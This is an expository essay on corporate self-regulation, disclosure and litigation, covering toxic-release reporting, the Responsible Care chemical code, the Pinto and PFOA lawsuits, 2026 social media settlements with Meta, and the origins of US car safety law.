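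Adding up pounds also treats all the chemicals as equally harmful. In 1995 the EPA added more than 200 chemicals to the list, which let researchers study how factories responded to reporting them for the first time. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011), in *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, found that large firms reduced their total pounds but, compared with smaller firms, made no significant cut in the most harmful emissions. News reports usually give the total, and a company can reduce that most cheaply by cutting whatever is heavy and easy to capture. Factories close to their company's headquarters made larger cuts, including in the most harmful emissions. Their managers may have worried more about pollution where they lived.

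### When the unmeasured part improves too

When a company improves what a test measures, whether the rest improves too depends partly on engineering. Extra steel on the left side of a RAV4 doesn't protect the passenger on the right. The equipment that refineries installed to control ordinary air pollution also captured toxic chemicals, so the air became cleaner than the rules on ordinary pollutants required. But toxic releases into water rose. A tester who can choose what to measure therefore does best to pick something that a company can't improve without improving the rest.

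Another option is to keep companies guessing. Suppose that strengthening one side of a car costs its maker 100 and a poor rating costs it 150 in lost sales (both numbers are hypothetical). If IIHS always tests the driver's side, the maker strengthens that side and ignores the other. If IIHS instead tosses a coin for each model and keeps the result secret, the maker compares three costs:

- strengthen neither side and lose 150;
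- strengthen one side for 100, with an even chance of losing 150, which comes to 175;
- strengthen both sides for 200.

If a poor rating costs the maker too little, it does nothing under a surprise test, and the driver is worse off than under the predictable test. If a poor rating costs 300, doing nothing costs the maker 300, strengthening one side costs 250 on average, and strengthening both costs 200, so it strengthens both. Surprise tests therefore work well only when the rating matters a lot to sales. This is a point in favour of IIHS's decision to start with the driver's side in 2012, before it knew how seriously makers would take the new test.

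IIHS could also start with half the problem because it would still be there to test the other half later. It has been adding tests since 1995, moving on to side impacts, roofs and tougher versions of its older tests as cars improved (IIHS, 2025). Insurers fund this work, and they save money when fewer people are hurt. Face-recognition audits depended on a few researchers with no comparable source of funding, as do many of the groups that now grade AI developers.

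Governments can fund measurement indefinitely, but companies can lobby to weaken it. Before December 2006, a factory could file a short form without quantities for less than 500 pounds of a chemical. The EPA then raised that limit to 5,000 pounds in most cases. *Environmental Justice Implications of Reduced Reporting Requirements of the Toxics Release Inventory* (2008) cites an official estimate that the public could lose the details in nearly 22,000 reports. People living near factories that could stop giving details altogether were more likely to be poor or to belong to a minority than people near factories whose reporting requirements stayed the same. Congress restored the old limits in 2009.

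## Responsible Care: a voluntary code written in answer to public anger

The gas leak at Bhopal, which led Congress to create the Toxics Release Inventory, also led the American chemical industry to adopt a code called Responsible Care in 1989. The code is a well-studied example of self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules and is responsible for enforcing them. Researchers could use the inventory to compare pollution from companies that joined with pollution from those that didn't.

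### How one company's accident became everyone's problem

The Bhopal leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Only Union Carbide was responsible, but most of the public, except people who lived within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. Bhopal was the worst of several well-publicised events in those years, so it doesn't account for the whole decline.

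Executives saw that their companies now depended on each other's safety. A Dow vice president recalled realising that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether this was true. They tracked other chemical companies' share prices for five days after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. Before Bhopal, a typical accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. In the five years after Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1 percent.

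These estimates are probably less certain than they look, because each accident produced hundreds of share-price movements that weren't independent of one another. Bui found the same weakness in studies of how investors reacted to the pollution figures.

### What the members agreed to do

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members that together made most of the industry's output. From 1990 they all had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in the association. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. The codes covered pollution, accidents in chemical processes, workers' health, transport, the safe use of products, and dealings with people living near plants.

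The codes listed practices companies should follow but set no results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it either by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association said companies could "move at the pace that's right for them", and at first nobody from outside checked their progress. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competitors that jointly punish one of their number can be sued under antitrust law, as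 advertisers who avoided X later were.

Members had promised to be open with the public, and outsiders could easily test that promise. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 members' plants in 1992 with nine questions about their policies. Of the 58 percent that responded, 17 percent answered every question, or about one in ten of all the plants called. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information the code required.

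### Peer pressure or a smoke screen

Some scholars nevertheless expected the code to work without penalties. Chief executives don't like looking worse than their peers, even in a closed meeting, and the association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year. Managers who attended might come to see pollution as their responsibility, or might just learn a cheaper way to reduce it.

Others expected companies to free ride, gaining a better reputation from membership while leaving the expensive work to other members. A common code also makes the worst companies harder for outsiders to pick out, because they all display the same commitment instead of each responding to criticism in its own way. King and Lenox worried about a "smoke screen" for this reason. A member that had an accident could also cite the code as proof that it had followed accepted practice. In the cost model, membership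 is a gesture that costs companies little and also lowers *q*, the chance that outsiders recognise a gesture for what it is.

King and Lenox tested the two theories on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using inventory data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

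The companies with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation were the most likely to join. They were larger, did more of their business in chemicals, and had names or brands that more business students recognised. They also polluted more than similar companies, which fits either theory, since a company that pollutes more has both more to learn about reducing pollution and more of it to hide.

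King and Lenox used two statistical models to examine what happened next, and got different results. In the first, they compared members with non-members, adjusting for size, past pollution and other measured differences, and found that members improved more slowly. In the second, they compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between companies, measured or not, and found that membership had no significant effect.

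Comparing each company with itself over time is the fairer test, but there was little evidence for it. Only companies that joined or left during the period are informative, and the number of members in the study grew from 130 to just 160. The adjustment for changes in production was also unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code had done harm, and more confident that it hadn't helped.

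They also found that the industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but members did not. One interpretation they offer is that the code did more to improve non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them.

### What happened to pollution

Selection bias remains a problem and could work in either direction. The companies that joined may have been those with the hardest pollution problems, or those that were about to clean up anyway.

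Economists often deal with this by using an instrumental variable, an outside influence that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't directly affect the outcome they are measuring. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain theirs in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* with the example of Dow. If local regulators make Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting the code's requirements then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. When it joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey regulators have no power. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier when events elsewhere lead their owners to join, membership is the most likely reason.

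For companies with only one plant, the researchers couldn't use this method and relied instead on other influences, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

The published version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the code. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of average cuts.

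The earlier version was less damning. It covered 2,735 plants and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, to adjust roughly for output. The main estimates showed no significant effect, and only some of the analyses found a rise, of 7 to 9 percent. The size of the increase therefore depends a good deal on the sample and method, and there may have been no increase at all. But even at the most favourable end of the earlier version's range of uncertainty, membership cut pollution per employee by only 2 percent.

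The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it in Louisiana, which is a strange assumption for a code meant to spread good practice. But in this example the error would make membership look better than it was, so correcting it would not help the case for Responsible Care.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest two reasons why joining might make pollution worse. Companies may treat membership as a substitute for cleaning up, or regulators may watch members less closely. Their results are also somewhat consistent with the theory of shared know-how, since the dirtiest plants fared better under the code than cleaner ones.

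### Why the same code might prevent accidents

By contrast, the same two economists found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 percent between 1988 and 2001, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. When they matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Both results favour the code, but the 69.3 percent figure shouldn't be taken as precise.

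The same code could reduce accidents without reducing pollution because companies have more to lose from an accident. In Barnett and King's data, an accident that injured a typical number of workers cost the company responsible about 1.4 percent of its share price within five days. If a worker died, it lost a further 2.6 percent. The harm from routine toxic releases falls mostly on the neighbours. A manager who learns how to prevent an explosion at an association meeting therefore has good reason to use the advice, whereas following advice on reducing releases may only add to the company's costs. An explosion is also difficult to hide. The industry had written the code in response to an accident, so managers may have started with the parts about accidents.

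The result on accidents is less secure than the one on pollution. For accidents, the economists used pressure from pollution regulators as the outside influence, assuming that it affected whether companies joined but not how many accidents their plants had. That assumption may not hold, because a company that replaces old equipment to satisfy an air-pollution rule may well have fewer leaks too.

Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents from membership. The code may have worked only in its early years, when Bhopal was a recent memory. Or members may have improved early and other companies caught up later, particularly after the government introduced a chemical process safety rule in 1992.

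### Adding outside auditors

The most obvious flaw in the original code was the lack of outside checks. The association addressed this in 2002 by approving a requirement that independent auditors certify every member. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had to complete their first certification by the end of 2007.

Researchers have so far found no benefit from certification. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. But serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. An earlier version of the paper, with a somewhat larger sample, included only 150 accidents over 16 years, fewer than 60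 of them at members' plants.

Pollution is a better test because plants report it every year. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on average emissions at 821 plants, although an early draft by some of the same researchers had found a reduction.

The scope of the audits may explain this. Auditors checked that a company had a proper system for managing its risks, but the code still didn't require any particular level of emissions. A company could pass the audit, follow all its own procedures, and release as much as before. Better auditing of those procedures therefore doesn't close the gap between means and ends described earlier.

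### When companies keep their promises

The American nuclear industry had more success with self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. Its founding chairman described each operator as "a hostage of each other licensee", and chemical executives spoke in similar terms after Bhopal. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

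The institute had a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of an operator to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Nuclear operators were also fewer than chemical companies and competed less, so the regulator may not fully explain the institute's success.

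*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) offers broader evidence that regulators matter. Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it when they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they only wanted to end the threat. Plants with poor records were also less likely to keep it.

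These findings fit Responsible Care well, because the code attracted dirtier companies, which joined while the public was angry with the whole industry. The findings also suggest that after campaigners frighten an industry into making promises, somebody has to keep inspecting its plants.

### What the industry gained

Responsible Care apparently protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after it began, a typical accident had a negligible effect on the share prices of other chemical companies, because accidents at members' plants no longer alarmed investors about the rest of the industry. Companies outside the code benefited as much as members did, without paying for it.

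When Barnett and King allowed for the time that had passed since Bhopal, they found that investors' fading memory of it explained little. They think members had become better at informing people before and after accidents. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his old fears, though he still thought it "ludicrous" to expect industry to be safe all the time.

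If members really were having fewer accidents, investors had some reason to feel reassured. But the code had not measurably reduced the industry's pollution.

A better reputation also has political value, and the association had existed since 1872 to protect its members from unwelcome regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the theory that companies restrain themselves to head off stricter laws. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so in this theory companies only need to do enough to make the campaign no longer worth the trouble.

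Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth 100 to the people living near chemical plants, and that winning it would cost them 60 (both numbers are hypothetical). If the companies do nothing, the residents campaign and end up 40 better off. If the companies voluntarily make a cut worth 41 to the residents, the law would add only 59, which is less than the 60 the campaign would cost. The residents therefore don't campaign, and they gain 41 instead of 40. The companies avoid the stricter law, so both sides are better off.

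The more easily the residents can organise, the more the companies have to offer. If a campaign would cost 90, a cut worth 11 is enough to prevent it, and if it would cost more than 100, the companies needn't offer anything. This may be one reason toxic releases fell further in states where more people belonged to environmental groups.

The residents gain only if the voluntary cut is real. If they accept a code they believe is worth 41 to them and it turns out to be worth nothing, they have given up a campaign that would have left them 40 better off. The studies of Responsible Care suggest this is a serious danger with pollution, and perhaps less of one with accidents. The companies gain whether or not the cut is real, as long as people believe them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiments suggest that people often do, since even modest voluntary measures reduced support for strict rules.

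It is harder to say whether Responsible Care prevented any laws. It didn't stop Congress from tightening the Clean Air Act in 1990, or the government from issuing its rule on chemical processes in 1992. Congress left its main law on industrial chemicals, which dated from 1976, largely unchanged until 2016, but ordinary lobbying alone could explain that.

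## Lawsuits: damages, disclosed documents and product changes

A lawsuit can give people living near a chemical plant access to the company's records and compensation for their injuries. Responsible Care gave them no right to either. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. A company that loses pays compensatory damages for the harm and sometimes punitive damages. A judge can also order the company to change its conduct, or turn a settlement into a court order.

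In the cost model, damages raise the threatened loss *L*. Discovery raises *q*, because a company can less easily pass off a token gesture as a real change when its opponents have read its files. But many plaintiffs seek only money, and a company that has paid for past harm may be free to continue the same conduct.

### The Ford Pinto

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small and cheap car, in 1970. Its petrol tank sat behind the rear axle, where a crash from behind could push the tank onto the bolts of the axle housing. Ford had found the problem in its own tests at only 21 miles per hour.

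In May 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's driver, Lily Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. Grimshaw and Gray's family sued. The appeal court's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) lists improvements that Ford could have made for a few dollars a car. One set of changes, costing $15.30 a car, would have protected the fuel tank in a crash at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

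In August 1977, before the case came to trial, the magazine *Mother Jones* published Mark Dowie's exposé *Pinto Madness*. Dowie estimated that 500 to 900 people had burned to death in Pintos, and accused Ford of calculating that paying for deaths was cheaper than preventing them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation the next month. In February 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. In May NHTSA told Ford that it had provisionally found a defect, and in June Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars to fit a plastic shield and a better filler pipe.

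The damages compensated the victims and punished Ford, but they didn't require it to fix any cars. NHTSA could order a recall, so its finding probably determined when Ford recalled the Pinto. But the article and the verdict had made it much harder for either Ford or the regulator to drop the matter. New Pintos were already safer by then, because a federal rule on rear crashes applied from the 1977 models onward. About eight years passed between Ford's tests and the recall.

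The law professor Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of the popular story is wrong. The best-known evidence in that story is a memo Ford prepared for NHTSA about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, which covered all American cars and light trucks, not just the Pinto. It compared the cost of a safety improvement, $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, with $49.5 million in benefits, counting each life saved as $200,000. NHTSA had supplied the value for a life, and the judge did not let Grimshaw's lawyers use the memo to argue for punitive damages. NHTSA had counted 27 deaths from fires after rear-end crashes in Pintos, far fewer than Dowie's figure of 500. The Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a car of its size.

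Schwartz still found that the Pinto's record was worse than average in the particular kind of crash at issue, and that there was good evidence Ford had put off cheap improvements to save money. I think his correction matters most because it implies that the harm a disclosed document does to a company's reputation is a poor measure of what the document proves. Most people misunderstood the memo, yet it damaged Ford enormously.

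### PFOA in West Virginia

DuPont began using PFOA, one of the best-known PFAS, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, in 1951. In 1999 Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a stream that ran from a DuPont landfill, sued the company. *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (Nathaniel Rich, 2016) describes how Tennant's lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained more than 110,000 pages of the company's files. By 1961 DuPont's researchers had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of laboratory animals, and by 1984 the company knew that the chemical had reached local drinking water.

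Tennant settled, which would normally have ended the matter. But in 2001 Bilott had sent the most important documents to the EPA, and a court refused DuPont's request to stop him from giving the government more. The EPA accused DuPont of withholding what it knew about the risks, and in 2005 the company agreed to a $16.5 million settlement.

Bilott also brought a class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone in the same position, for people in six water districts. Residents could show that they had drunk PFOA, but it was hard to prove that it had harmed them, because hardly anyone had studied its effects on people and there was no way to tell from a kidney cancer what had caused it.

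In the 2004 settlement, DuPont agreed to pay $70 million, offer filters to the water districts, and fund a panel of three independent epidemiologists to do the missing research on whether PFOA was linked to disease. If the panel found a probable link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont would not dispute in later trials that PFOA could cause it. If the panel found none, residents would give up the right to sue over that disease. The residents' lawyers used much of the $70 million to pay people about $400 each for health histories and blood samples, and some 69,000 took part.

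In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. About 3,500 people then pursued claims. Juries found for the first three plaintiffs. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off to hold its Teflon business, settled the rest for $671 million. Later settlements provided $83 million in 2021 for other people who had fallen ill and nearly $1.2 billion in 2023 for public water systems across the country.

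The filters did more for the residents' future health than any of these payments. Bartell and colleagues (2010) took blood samples from people in two of the districts and found that PFOA levels fell by about a quarter in the year after filtration began, a measured drop in exposure that few campaigns can show.

The suit had a less direct influence on the use of PFOA. In 2006 the EPA, acting partly on documents that Bilott had sent it, asked eight manufacturers to eliminate the chemical by 2015. Most of the eight were not defendants in West Virginia, so the residents' suit can't have put the same pressure on all of them. DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013, 29 years after learning that it was in the water. DuPont's replacement for it, GenX, is another PFAS and later turned up in drinking water in North Carolina.

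### Social media and young users

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields social media companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. The thousands of families, school districts and states now suing these companies therefore focus on product design, such as endless feeds and night-time notifications. Some families suing the makers of AI chatbots make a similar argument.

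In the first individual case to reach a jury, in Los Angeles in early 2026, jurors found against Meta and Google's YouTube and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July, with Meta contesting the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). During the next Los Angeles trial, that autumn, Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled, followed by Snap, the last of the four defendants, on 2 November (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026)).

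The same four companies also paid $27 million between them to settle a school district's case in rural Kentucky before trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. It was one of about 1,200 similar cases. The next test case, brought by schools in Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027. None of these individual or school cases has yet produced a public order to change a product.

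The states have won more. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times and set the penalty at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million to address harm to young people's mental health, including $420 million for treatment (PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, 2026). He also ordered Meta to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, restrict AI chatbots and display warnings. But these safeguards apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal (PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

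Later that month, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while denying wrongdoing. Florida is still suing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the payments at $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.2 billion if Meta's rivals accept similar obligations. The often-quoted figure of $18 billion includes a separate deal with Texas.

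A judge entered the settlement as a court order on 26 August, so Meta can't simply reverse it as it reversed its fact-checking. The order's main terms for users under 18 have some large exceptions:

| What Meta must do | What the order allows |
|---|---|
| Limit use to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count, and a parent can lift the limit |
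| Block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging still works, and a parent can lift the block |
| Offer a feed without personalised recommendations | The personalised feed stays unless the teenager or a parent changes it |
| Let teenagers turn off autoplay | Autoplay stays on unless the teenager or a parent changes it |
| Hide the number of likes | A parent can restore it |

The time limits are stricter than New Mexico's, since two hours a day comes to about 60 hours a month. The weakest terms concern recommendations, on which Meta's advertising business depends most. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He also compared the daily limit to a ration of two hours of cigarettes. He was more positive about the age-check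 rules, because they include targets and independent testing. For example, if Meta uses a commercial method, after a year it must mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults.

Some of the order only preserves Meta's existing practices. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists private Instagram accounts for teenagers among the practices it will maintain. Requiring Meta to keep them still has some value, as it did when a settlement made the closure of Beacon permanent.

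As of early December 2026, it is too soon to know whether the new terms work. Meta has until late December to add prompts that interrupt long sessions and to offer the non-personalised feed, and until late February 2027 to make most of the other product changes. The internal slide about Instagram and teenage girls' body image that Frances Haugen made public dated from 2019. If Meta meets the deadlines, it will introduce the daily limit more than seven years after that research.

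Teenagers may also spend the time on other apps. Meta says that they "simply move to another" when one restricts them. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, Meta's limit will fall to one hour per app and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. For the states, $5 billion depends on conditions that include the other companies' acceptance. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for this arrangement. TikTok settled with Alabama a month later on terms that look similar but are weaker. It will pay Alabama $116 million, and a further $184 million if enough other states settle too.

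### Proof and secrecy

A blood test could identify PFOA's victims, but establishing what the chemical had done to them still took a court settlement and seven years of research. Social media cases are harder in one respect. Because nearly every American teenager uses the apps, no one can easily tell how one girl's life would have gone without them, and a company can blame her family, her school or the posts themselves.

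States can partly avoid this problem in consumer-protection cases, where they have to prove that Meta misled people but not what made any particular child ill. They can use Meta's own research and public statements as evidence. They do need evidence of cause when they ask for money to treat the harm. The New Mexico judge concluded that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. This is one trial judge's finding and can be appealed.

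Strong evidence against a company also gives it a reason to settle early. TikTok settled the first Los Angeles case in January, on undisclosed terms, a day after a campaign group published court documents about it. The group, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), credited the documents for the settlement, but the imminent trial is enough to explain it. The Oakland settlement cut short a planned six-week trial in which Mark Zuckerberg would probably have testified. A family that needs money for treatment has every right to accept an offer, but other families then learn less about the product.

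Some disclosure will continue under the order against Meta. An independent auditor will have access to the company's data, systems and staff, and the public will get summaries of the findings (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). However, the auditor's recommendations are largely non-binding, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

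Keller raises a more fundamental objection, that states are using private deals to obtain rules that the First Amendment's protection of free speech might stop them from passing as laws. The teenagers whose access the deals restrict had no part in negotiating them and no clear way to challenge them. But elected officials negotiated the terms, and a judge approved them.

### Damages as a cost of business

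In the Pinto case, the judge cut the punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million. Spread over the 1.5 million recalled cars, the jury's figure was $83 a car and the judge's was $2.33. The $15.30 package of improvements would have cost far less than the first figure but more than the second. Ford faced many other suits, so its full bill was larger, but judges' power to reduce punitive damages limits how far a single jury can change a company's calculations. In 2003 the US Supreme Court tightened the limits further, holding that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation; the Pinto jury had awarded about 50 times.

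Delay makes damages cheaper still. An investment of $29 million in 1984, growing at 10 percent a year, would have covered DuPont's whole $671 million settlement in 2017. DuPont might never have had to pay if Tennant had not found a persistent lawyer. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales used DuPont's own documents to conclude that polluting had been a rational choice for the company, given the odds of anyone finding out, but a terrible one for society.

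Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion for its settlement in a single quarter, an amount any management would take seriously. But the guaranteed payments to the states come to about $1.2 billion a year, which is less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, when it took in $59.4 billion. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Tech Policy Press (2026) that Meta had a long record of apologising, paying and "moving on".

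The court order makes it harder for Meta to pay the states and move on, because the time limits still apply after it pays. The settlement also leaves Meta open to suits by families and school districts. The next case may also be harder for a company to afford. New Mexico, which didn't join the settlement, has since won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate privacy case, about twice the total guaranteed to the 47 states.

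However, the order's daily limit and night block last only five years unless Meta's competitors adopt them too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, says legislation could have a more permanent effect on the causes of the harm than the settlement.

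## Car safety: how a campaign became binding law

In 1966 the US Congress passed a law under which the federal government sets minimum safety standards for every new car sold in the country. Doctors, officials and writers had already spent more than a decade pressing car makers to improve safety, at first by asking them to act voluntarily.

### Ford tries to sell safety

By the mid-1950s, researchers knew a lot about how crashes hurt people. A Cornell University study found that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, though many drivers believed it would save them. In 1954 the American Medical Association asked car makers to consider fitting seat belts in every car. The American College of Surgeons made a longer list of requests in 1955, including doors that stay shut on impact. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history commissioned by the road-safety agency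 NHTSA, describes these requests as appeals to the industry's goodwill. In November 1955 a Michigan doctor proposed that the medical association ask for federal regulation.

Ford came closest to doing what the doctors wanted. It advertised its 1956 models for their "Lifeguard Design" and offered seat belts as an option, while General Motors (GM) disputed the value of belts and tried to discourage their use. Ford soon dropped the campaign, and the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Time's *Why Cars Must—and Can—Be Made Safer* reported that Lee Iacocca, a Ford vice president, was still repeating in the 1960s that "Styling sells cars and safety does not".

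Ronan thinks the industry drew the wrong lesson. One in seven buyers of new Fords ordered belts, far more than the company had expected, even though the belts of the time were uncomfortable and tended to damage clothes. These orders show that some people who were already buying a Ford would pay extra for belts, but not whether safety would win customers from GM, which Ford's managers also needed to know. Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed action on car safety for almost another decade, and suggests it may have helped bring about the regulation that followed.

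### The hearings, the book and the detectives

Congress began with three small laws, passed between 1962 and 1964, on brake fluid, seat belts and cars the government bought for its own use, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety* (Canis, 2021), a report for Congress. On 22 March 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff opened a much broader inquiry into what the government was doing about road deaths. It held 11 hearings over the next year and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022).

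In November 1965, Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had worked on road safety as a consultant to the Labor Department, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The industry and the safety groups it helped to fund had long concentrated on careless drivers, or "the nut behind the wheel". Nader argued that people will always make mistakes, so engineers should design cars that protect them when they do. He gave particular attention to GM's Chevrolet Corvair, claiming that the 1960–63 models tended to go out of control and roll over. The book sold steadily but not spectacularly, according to *A Moment in Time*, a history published by the Federal Highway Administration (Weingroff, 2021).

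Meanwhile, GM had hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to look for information that would discredit Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives about why he wasn't married and whether he was antisemitic. Nader testified to Ribicoff's subcommittee on 10 February 1966. When he returned to the Capitol the next day, two men followed him into a Senate office building, and a police officer told them to leave. The subcommittee's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

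On 9 March, after newspapers had reported the story, GM admitted to what it called a "routine investigation". Its president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised hearing on 22 March, but denied that the company was interested in his politics or sex life. Nader sued, and his lawyers obtained a recording that one of the detectives had secretly made, in which GM's lawyer asked about both subjects and said the company wanted "to shut him up". GM settled in 1970 for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and Nader promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring GM.

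The hearing made the book a bestseller. It also hurt the Corvair, though the car had already been getting bad publicity. In 1966, Time reported that Corvair sales so far that year were half those of the same period in 1965, and that GM faced about 130 lawsuits alleging negligent design.

The lost sales did little for safety, because GM had already replaced the suspension that Nader criticised. Buyers avoided the improved Corvair while other people kept driving the old one. The case against the old one may also have been weaker than it seemed. According to The New Republic's *Nader and the Corvair*, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had hired Nader at the Labor Department, thought Nader was wrong about the car. In 1972 government tests found that the early Corvair was no more likely to roll over than similar cars of its time. As with the Pinto, the famous story about the car was a poor guide to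 how dangerous it was. Nader's general argument for safer design didn't depend on the Corvair, since seat belts and stronger doors protect people in any car.

### Would the law have come without the scandal?

Some federal law was probably coming anyway. President Lyndon Johnson backed legislation in his State of the Union address in January 1966, before the detectives followed Nader into the Senate building. He sent Congress a bill on 2 March, a week before GM's admission. About 49,000 people died on American roads in 1965, and Ribicoff's hearings had been publicising the problem for a year.

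But Johnson's bill would have allowed the government to set standards for cars without requiring it to. Ribicoff wanted the standards to be mandatory. Car makers opposed him, but the Senate Commerce Committee took his side in June, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The committee set a deadline of 31 January 1967 for the first standards and 31 January 1968 for revised ones. The Senate passed the bill 76–0. The House passed an even stronger version in August, by 317–0 in Weingroff's account and 371–0 in the Association's. The trade paper *Automotive News* wrote that the law was "much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months ago".

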